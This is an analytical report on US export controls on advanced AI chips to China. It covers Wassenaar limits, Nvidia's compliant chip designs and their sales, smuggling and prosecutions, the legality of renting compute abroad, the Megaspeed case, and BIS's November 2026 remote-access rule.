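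The Wassenaar list had no limit specifically for AI chips, though it did control complete computers above 70 "weighted teraflops." In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) wrote that no other country controlled the processors covered by the October 2022 rule, because they had so many commercial uses. (Wolf had earlier run export administration at the Commerce Department.)

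A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. The Wassenaar Arrangement counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, then multiplies the result by 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the processor's design. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, but AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which take less time and memory to process. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers therefore scores zero, even if it trains AI models quickly.

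An AI chip that performed 300 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers but 10 trillion on 64-bit numbers would score either 9 or 3 weighted teraflops. Eight of these chips sharing memory in one server would score 72 or 24, so the server might just exceed the limit. A buyer could stay under the limit by ordering smaller servers and connecting them over a network, because the Wassenaar calculation does not add up processors linked that way. Large AI systems consist of many servers linked by networks.

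For a single machine with shared memory, the Wassenaar limit was much stricter than the October 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which starts at 100 petaflops, or 100,000 teraflops. But according to BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), members agreed in December 2021 to raise the limit from 29 to 70 because ordinary business servers were approaching the old figure. BIS put the higher limit into US law in March 2023, five months after it had restricted AI chips. The two actions were consistent because the controls measured different things, but they also show how little the older control had to do with AI.

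The claim that existing Wassenaar controls were enough therefore fails for AI chips and for the equipment for making chips at 14 nm and below, both of which BIS set out to restrict. It holds up better if the only aim is to stop sales of military goods and sales to known military users, which older rules already restricted. Rasser and Wolf point out that the October 2022 rule instead dealt with unmodified commercial products. A critic who rejects BIS's argument about military-civil fusion could therefore consistently say that the old controls were enough, but would be disputing BIS's aim rather than the technical coverage of the lists.

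### Whether controls by one country would leak

*Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (Vaughan and Feng, 2022), an article published a week after the rule, summarizes the case that advocates of a new allied regime make against acting alone. They argue that a determined buyer finds a supplier in a third country, and that supplier then takes business from the country that imposed the controls.

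How far this applied in 2022 depended on the product, and it applied little to AI chips. According to Rasser and Wolf, every fab uses some American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule brought every advanced AI chip under US control, wherever it was made. A Taiwanese or South Korean foundry could not legally take over the business. Smuggling remained possible, but that is an enforcement failure that a Wassenaar listing would not have prevented either.

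For equipment, however, BIS had limited its new list to American-made tools that had no foreign equivalent at the time, mainly from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Rasser and Wolf judged that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could produce substitutes within months. They warned that without matching controls in those countries, Chinese companies might have equivalent tools as early as 2023. The restriction on US persons had a similar weakness, since a Dutch or Japanese engineer working for a non-American company could still service machines in an advanced Chinese fab.

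Even so, at least one foreign supplier expected to lose business because of the American rule alone. In late October 2022, before the Dutch government had adopted any matching control, the Dutch company ASM International (which is separate from ASML) expected to lose 40 percent of its sales in China because of the US controls. China accounted for about 16 percent of its revenue, so the expected loss was roughly 6 percent of the total. A forecast made within weeks of the rule is weak evidence about later sales, but it suggests that foreign firms could not simply ignore the American restrictions.

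The critics were therefore largely right about equipment, at least for the period before other governments acted, and largely wrong about chips. BIS's conduct supports them on equipment. In 2023 it set a zero *de minimis* threshold for the less precise of the two tiers of immersion machines when they were for advanced Chinese fabs, but waived it if the exporting country had put the machines on its own control list. The provision gave BIS authority over foreign machines that its earlier rule had only partly covered, and gave other governments a reason to take over the licensing themselves.

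### Whether the United States could have won agreement first

Wassenaar members could still agree on controls for chip technology shortly before the rule. At the December 2021 meeting that raised the computer limit, they also added software for designing GAAFET chips to the control list. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to Russia on a large scale. Members proposed a range of new controls during 2022 and 2023, including some on advanced chipmaking. The Russian delegation objected, and only minor and editorial changes passed. The December 2022 list, the first after BIS's rule, still had a K of 0.35 and no control on AI chips.

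So BIS could have waited a long time for Wassenaar's approval. A proposal might have fared better before 2022, but it would still have needed the support of the Netherlands, which disagreed with the United States about where to set the limit.

The realistic alternative was a deal among the few countries that make the equipment. American, Japanese and Dutch companies supply about 90 percent of the world's advanced chipmaking tools, so three governments could achieve most of what Wassenaar's 42 members could. Rasser and Wolf report that White House officials had been discussing this with the Dutch and Japanese governments since President Biden took office in January 2021, but had no agreement when BIS acted 21 months later. The Dutch government was willing to block exports for military use but apparently saw a commercial fab at 14 nm as too indirect a threat. It also had to consider ASML's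 sales. Japan was more sympathetic but had no incentive to act without the Netherlands.

Vaughan and Feng doubted that any broad coalition could last. They pointed to CoCom, in which European allies traded more with the Soviet Union than the United States did and gradually won large cuts to the list of restricted goods. China is far more important to the world economy than the Soviet Union was, and they argued that it also poses less of a direct threat to many American allies. They concluded that a new regime would probably attract less support than CoCom and impose less severe restrictions.

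They turned out to be partly wrong. Japan's license requirement took effect in July 2023, nine months after the American rule, and covers tools for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning, among others. The Dutch requirement followed in September 2023 and covered ASML's immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, along with some deposition tools. A year later, the Netherlands extended it to two older immersion models that BIS had been controlling through its zero *de minimis* threshold. Neither country's rules name China, though both governments can refuse licenses for sales there.

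But Vaughan and Feng were right that allies would accept less than the United States wanted. Japan and the Netherlands controlled listed equipment, but did not copy the American restrictions on ordinary goods destined for advanced fabs or forbid their citizens to work on machines there. The legal basis of the US persons rule was that support for advanced chipmaking in China counted as support for weapons of mass destruction, and one commenter had told BIS that no ally took this view. Another thought it very unlikely that allies would ever restrict the production of basic chipmaking tools, which were already widely available in China. BIS answered that it gave priority to working with other governments, but did not say any had agreed.

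The other open question is whether acting alone helped persuade the allies to adopt controls. Rasser and Wolf present the October 2022 rule as a way for the White House to show that it had "skin in the game," since the first companies to lose sales were American. That is plausible, and the timing fits, because nearly two years of talks had produced nothing and matching controls followed within a year of the rule. But the talks might have succeeded in 2023 anyway. Even so, waiting for them would have given Chinese fabs time to buy American tools, as they could with Dutch and Japanese tools, which remained easier to obtain until those governments' controls took effect.

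Other Wassenaar members have since adopted some of the blocked proposals through national law, including the United Kingdom and Canada in 2024 and many other advanced economies by the end of 2025. *Lithography Equipment*, an undated entry on a Latvian government website, uses Wassenaar's numbering and 45 nm limit, and adds the same 1.50 nm overlay limit as the Dutch and American rules. Wassenaar itself appears not to have adopted the main US controls as of December 2026, more than three years after BIS described them as awaiting its approval.

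## Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

The Wassenaar lists had no limit for AI chips, so BIS wrote its own in October 2022. About a month later Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, announced a product for China that fell just below the limit. BIS tightened the limit in 2023, and Nvidia again designed chips to comply. Chinese companies could buy these chips legally, so sales of them show how much computing power would have reached China even if nobody had broken the rules.

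### The 2022 limit

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.

Multiplying by bit length puts different precisions on one scale. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying either figure by its bit length gives 4,992. Its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 GB/s. The A100 barely met both conditions, which suggests BIS set the figures with that chip in mind. Its successor, the H100, far exceeded both, with 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a 900 GB/s link.

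Link speed matters in training because developers split a large model among many chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. Gaming cards mostly work alone, so the link-speed condition exempted fast graphics cards. It also let Nvidia make a chip legal to export by slowing the link without changing the processor. The A800 was an A100 with its link slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with its link slowed to the same speed.

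How much the H800's slower data transfer delays training depends on how much time a chip spends waiting for data. If one training step takes an H100 100 milliseconds of calculation and 10 milliseconds of waiting, the wait on an H800 grows to 22.5 milliseconds and the whole step takes about 11 percent longer. Programmers can reduce this delay by having the chip calculate while data is in transit, as DeepSeek's engineers later did with their H800s. BIS's finding that these chips were nearly as useful for training is therefore credible.

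Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers to about 1 trillion operations per second, from at least 34 trillion on the H100. That made the H800 a poor chip for the scientific simulations used in weapons design, but it was still very good for AI.

Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and the other destinations affected by the rules had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. For the quarter that ended in October 2023, that would be roughly $3 billion to $3.6 billion. Although the figure includes some other countries, it leaves little doubt that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from buying large numbers of nearly unrestricted chips in the first year.

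### The 2023 limits

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, partly to simplify the calculation, after revising the limits with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. The new test starts from total processing performance, which is the old speed figure under a new name. BIS added a second measure, performance density:

*performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters*

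The area counts only silicon made with non-planar transistors, the kind used at 16 nm and below. The strictest tier covers data center chips that have either

- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

A lower tier, for which exporters could use a shorter notification procedure, covers data center chips below those limits that have either

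- a total processing performance of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more, or
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more.

The density limit is meant to stop companies from dividing one powerful chip into several small ones. Four chips rated at 1,700 each would pass a test based only on the 4,800 threshold, yet together they would outperform an A100. If each measured 200 square millimeters, it would have a density of 8.5 and fall under the strictest tier.

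The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters. Dividing 4,992 by 826 gives a density of 6.04, so the A100 slightly exceeds both of the top limits, again. For the H800, 989 × 16 gives a total processing performance of 15,824, and dividing by its area of 814 square millimeters gives a density of 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the limits, and the H800's slow link no longer exempted it. The rule took effect on November 17, but BIS told Nvidia on October 23 that the license requirement for the A800, H800 and several other chips applied immediately.

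Nvidia's answer was the H20. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of the processing capacity switched off:

- 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400;
- 2,368 ÷ 814 square millimeters = 2.91, under 3.2.

The H20 would have fallen into the lower tier of the controls with another 2 trillion operations per second, an increase of 1.4 percent. Nvidia also planned two smaller chips that were close to other limits. The L20 had a performance density of about 3.14, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a total processing performance of about 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

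Nvidia still cut back the H20 far more than it had the H800. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and gives memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, in terabytes per second (TB/s).

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
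| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing speed, but it has more memory bandwidth because BIS had never limited that. Nvidia could also restore the speed of the link between chips to 900 GB/s because BIS no longer limited it.

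### Why the H20 is good at running models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. It does very little arithmetic with each parameter, so the speed at which it can read from memory often limits how fast it generates text.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate each token, a chip must read all the parameters from memory, which takes an H20 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 about 21. The arithmetic for one token is about 140 billion operations, which takes the H20 half a millisecond, so the memory reads limit its speed. When serving one user, the H20 can therefore produce up to 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100.

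The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with each user. In this example, the H20 reaches its processing limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. The H20 is also slow with long prompts, because a chip can process all the words of a prompt together, which makes processing speed the limit. A Chinese company running a popular chatbot would still prefer H100s, but H20s would be quite useful to it.

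The 2023 limits left a gap. BIS wrote them mainly with training in mind, and AI companies then began to build reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models partly by having them generate large amounts of text and rewarding the good attempts, so a chip that runs models quickly now also helps with some kinds of training.

### H20 sales, 2024 to 2025

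The 2023 limits sharply cut legal sales for a time. Nvidia said China's share of its data center revenue fell to a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter that ended in January 2024, which implies around $1 billion in sales there. Little else could have caused so sudden a drop while demand for AI chips was booming everywhere else.

Nvidia then began shipping the H20 in volume. Its revenue from China and Hong Kong, including gaming cards and other products, rose from $10.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $17.1 billion in the next. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell over a million H20s that year for about $12 billion.

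A million H20s have the raw processing speed of about 150,000 H100s. If an H100 would have cost Chinese buyers about $27,000, the $12 billion spent on the H20s could have bought some 440,000 H100s. On these rough figures, the 2023 limits reduced the processing speed Chinese buyers got for their money by about two-thirds. They lost much less memory bandwidth, if any, so the limits had a large effect on training models and a small effect on running them.

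On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, two strengths that the 2023 limits did not cover. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

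The government reversed course in July and began issuing licenses. In August it announced that it would take 15 percent of the proceeds. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation to put this into effect, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July. Kress thought sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if political obstacles eased, according to Fortune.

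Nvidia's H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter covered by its November 2025 earnings call. According to VectorShift's summary of the call, Nvidia said large orders never arrived because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The press also reported that officials were urging companies to buy domestic chips instead.

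The collapse of H20 sales is weak evidence that the 2022 and 2023 rules worked, because the chip complied with both. A new US license requirement stopped the sales in April. Licenses were available after July, but Chinese buyers, under pressure from their own government, mostly did not buy the chip.

### The H200 and the return of faster chips

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The January 2026 rule implemented this by allowing case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,824 and 4.8 TB/s. BIS had finally added a memory limit, but set it above the bandwidth of every chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

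Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips in China. The B200 has a total processing performance of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8 TB/s, both well over the limits. Nvidia had lobbied to sell a reduced version in China, and TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, said the company was "disappointed" that it could not ship the current generation there.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the new policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled chips and those China could buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Both numbers appear to be based on Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip. Its total processing performance at 4-bit precision is about 56,000, which is 23.6 times that of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. The 4-bit comparison favors the B300 because the H20 and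 H200 are Hopper chips, which have no special hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the gap would be about 15 times with the H20 and 2.3 times with the H200. On either measure, approving the H200 removed most of the gap.

The study also found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the newest chip's speed relative to a fixed limit would grow more than fourfold in three years. Memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years, so the same ratio for bandwidth would not quite double. A chip like the H20 therefore falls behind much faster in training than in running models.

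BIS gave up this effect when it raised the limit. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so the H200 was two generations behind. Sullivan had rejected this sliding scale, which lets China buy chips a couple of generations old, in 2022.

Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had American licenses for the H200 by mid-July, but deliveries remained negligible. China had blocked imports, but in August it began to grant import licenses case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest internet companies, took the first deliveries. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. According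 to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. That was about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue. At roughly $27,000 per chip, the price press reports have given for the H200, the sales would be about 89,000 chips.

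Nvidia's revenue is a misleading measure of what China gained. The $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2025 would be around 380,000 chips at $12,000 each. The 89,000 H200s would have about one and a half times the total processing speed of those H20s for roughly half the money, but little more than a quarter of their total memory bandwidth. The H200 also has full 64-bit processing speed, which Nvidia had removed from the H800 and H20 and which matters more to weapons laboratories than to companies that build chatbots.

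The sales then stopped. Kress, by now interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, said on November 17 that Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no revenue from them. The halt in shipments is stronger evidence than the forecast, because Nvidia's August forecast had also assumed no such revenue for the quarter that brought in the $2.4 billion. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) described the halt as raising doubts about the whole licensing arrangement.

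It is hard to say who ended the trade. BIS had released its rule on foreign data centers that week, and Washington was questioning Nvidia about its compliance with export rules. Nvidia's board took over direct supervision of export compliance on the day Kress spoke. But China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). American licenses for the H200 were still in place, at least formally, when Nvidia stopped selling it to China.

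### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang had long argued that selling to China served American interests. In April 2026, he said that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country." Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had similarly said, when the government reversed itself on the H20, that the United States should sell China enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

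The argument depends mostly on software. Developers who use Nvidia chips write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and often reduces performance. Each Chinese developer who stays with CUDA is one fewer customer for Huawei, which then has less revenue for research and fewer users to find faults in its software. Nvidia also earns money to spend on its next generation of chips, and the US government can still cut off a supply that China needs.

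Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese AI developers lack most, and that selling chips supplies it. They doubt that the sales would take many customers from Huawei. If Huawei can sell every AI chip it produces, then 89,000 H200s add to China's total and Huawei loses nothing. Imports take business from Chinese chipmakers only if those companies have output they cannot sell. Which side is right in the short run therefore depends largely on China's production capacity, and the case for selling gets stronger as that capacity grows.

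The opponents' second point is that Beijing, more than Nvidia, decides how dependent China becomes. According to Technopolis News, Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better hardware from Nvidia. Beijing acted accordingly in 2025 and 2026, turning down most of the chips that Washington had approved. Such a government can also let in just enough foreign chips to cover a shortage, then shut them out once domestic ones are ready.

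American policy also weakened the argument. Dependence gives the United States leverage only while buyers expect the supply to continue. Chinese companies lost legal access to the A800 and H800 in 2023 and to the H20 in April 2025, each time with almost no notice, which gave them good reason to look for alternatives. Analysts quoted in Ng's *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (2026) expected the latest upheaval to put short-term pressure on Chinese AI companies and speed up domestic chip development. Experts in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) predicted the same shift, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper, which has reason to present American controls as self-defeating.

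The financial part of the argument was also weak in 2026. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, and Kress said that demand for newer chips would protect its overall revenue from the loss of China. When supply is that short, the factory capacity used for a chip sold to ByteDance could often have made one for an American customer. Losing the Chinese market, which Nvidia has estimated at about $50 billion a year, would matter more in a slump, or if Chinese chipmakers used a protected home market to grow into competitors abroad.

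Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips survived the interruptions in legal sales. A Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), identified more than $3 billion of computing projects in China designed around restricted Nvidia processors. The projects' planners evidently still preferred Nvidia, even though the legal supply of its AI chips had been unreliable since April 2025.

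## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Chinese companies that could not legally buy the Nvidia chips they wanted could buy smuggled ones or rent time on chips in data centers outside China. Smuggling broke the 2022 and 2023 rules, while renting was mostly legal until November 2026. Both worked against the aim of denying China advanced chips, because a developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns.

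### How many chips smugglers brought in

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known estimate in a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Working from public evidence, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median is useful mainly as an order of magnitude. The estimate excludes chips that reached China in other ways, such as the processors TSMC made that ended up with Huawei.

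In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade to conclude that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington blocked the H20. The most popular was the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A server with eight B200s sold for up to about $490,000, or $61,000 a chip, so $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 of them. At that rate, about 65,000 would arrive in a year, with the processing speed of some 150,000 H100s. That is close to the median for 2024, but it covers a different year and is a minimum.

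### Prosecutions

The US Justice Department has brought several cases over Nvidia chips. The table gives their status when prosecutors announced them.

| Announced | Defendants | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people who ran a California company, ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Charged |
| November 2025 | Four people, in a Florida case | $3.9 million in payments from China; 400 A100s exported | Charged |
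| December 2025 | A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly so | Pleaded guilty |
| March 2026 | Three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro | $2.5 billion in servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, at least $510 million of which went to China | Charged |

Singapore separately charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in a case involving $390 million of servers.

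The Super Micro case is far larger than the others, but the $2.5 billion covers everything the Southeast Asian company bought. Prosecutors specifically traced $510 million of those purchases to China, shipped over a few weeks in April and May 2025. At $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, $510 million would buy around 10,000 chips. The Texas case might add about 4,000 more.

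Even if all $2.5 billion of servers had gone to China, that would amount to only about 40,000 to 60,000 chips over two years, well below Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 alone. Either the authorities have missed most of the smuggling or the estimate is too high. The prosecutions do show that smuggling involved more than a few people carrying chips in suitcases, which was the most optimistic view.

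### Why renting was mostly legal

US export controls apply when someone exports an item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a country. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there. The company sends in data and instructions, and gets back a trained model or a model's answers. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that selling computing capacity as a service was not in itself an export of the equipment.

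The October 2022 rule did not change this, because its restriction on supercomputer uses applied only to machines in China. The October 2023 chip rule stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for their foreign subsidiaries without a license, but a Singaporean or Malaysian company could still buy the same chips without one and rent them to those subsidiaries. BIS had not extended the license requirement to either country.

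BIS knew about the gap by October 2023, when it asked for public comments on how to deal with cloud computing. Three months later, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the chip controls to remote access.

BIS warned in May 2025, however, that a computing provider might need a license if it knew a Chinese customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster calls the November 2026 rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable," so some past deals may be open to dispute.

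Ordinary commercial rentals abroad carried fairly little legal risk. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia that it could not have legally imported into China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded by Alice Huang in 2023, bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today. The case involves both renting, which may have been legal, and suspected smuggling.

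Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. The total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it does not measure the chips China obtained. About $300 million of it was in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, and much of the rest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore unit of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Apex agreed to take Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028.

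Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*, puts the Alibaba unit's deposits at $3.6 billion. The same records include an $804 million order for GB300 systems, which use Blackwell chips, from a supplier linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur. At about $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, the order would cover about 14,000 chips. If Megaspeed installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba, that may have been legal at the time. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, says the New York Times reported one such arrangement, in which a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

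The evidence of chips inside China involves far less equipment but is more serious legally. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. One of them, Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a $14 million loan. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the rack's 72 chips to a customer in Malaysia (Radar Digital, *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia*, 2026). This is good evidence that a complete Blackwell system reached the mainland, but one rack does not show that Megaspeed's billions of dollars in equipment also went there.

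On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex on the Entity List. Exporters now need a license to supply them with anything under US jurisdiction, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not state that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The legal standard for a listing does not require such a finding. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

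BIS was late to list Megaspeed. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, but BIS didn't list the company for another 17 months. Until then, other suppliers could still do business with it under the ordinary rules.

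### What Nvidia's chief executive said about diversion

In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that a Blackwell system was hard to smuggle because it weighed nearly two tons, but the rack in Shanghai was a Blackwell system.

By December 2026 Huang no longer defended that position. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell the machines to data centers and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

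Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. He replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he gave a narrower assurance than in 2025, saying he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. That could be true even if many of Nvidia's chips reached China through companies it trusted.

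What Nvidia believed matters legally because a chip company is generally not liable for what resellers do with its products unless it has "knowledge" that they intend to divert them, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. But a company that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it cannot protect itself by avoiding the answers. Huang testified that Nvidia first became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers. Nvidia then stopped the sales, which suggests that it took the warning seriously, at least by June 2025.

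The two statements show that Nvidia's assurances were poor evidence that the controls were working, though they do not prove that Huang knew of smuggling in May 2025. His testimony added little detail about the scale of the smuggling. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that in a private House interview on December 1, he said more than 200 times, by the committees' count, that he did not know or could not recall.

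### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, BIS closed much of the gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced computing abroad, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

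Morrison Foerster explains that the limit is a combined total processing performance of 12 million across all the chips that such customers use at one data center, or at several linked to work as one. An H100 is rated at 15,824, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The newer B300 is rated at about 56,000, so the limit equals only about 214 B300s, or three racks. A small company can still rent enough chips to run its products, but Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed would probably be far over the limit.

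The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. BIS gave data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions," so existing rentals can continue at least until then.

A second part requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The license requirement lets BIS examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave, which it could not do under the 2023 rules.

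BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it did not think they posed the same threat. But a data center can use the same chips to train a language model. The exemption therefore depends on knowing what customers do with the chips, which BIS had said in 2022 was too hard to verify in China.

China's Commerce Ministry said on November 17 that it firmly opposed the rule, the state-owned Global Times reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). As of early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short a time to judge its effect.

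### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

GAO found in a separate June 2025 review that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, growing by $97 million, and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Those positions cover the whole agency, including licensing, and every product it controls. About $58 million of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, when the chip controls began, but BIS spent it mainly on controls against Russia and a new office for the security of American information technology.

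BIS had no long-term staffing plan and had last done agency-wide workforce planning in 2016. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to make such a plan, then told GAO in December 2025 that it would not respond further. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice its 2024 funding. Avellar and Grunewald doubt even this would be enough.

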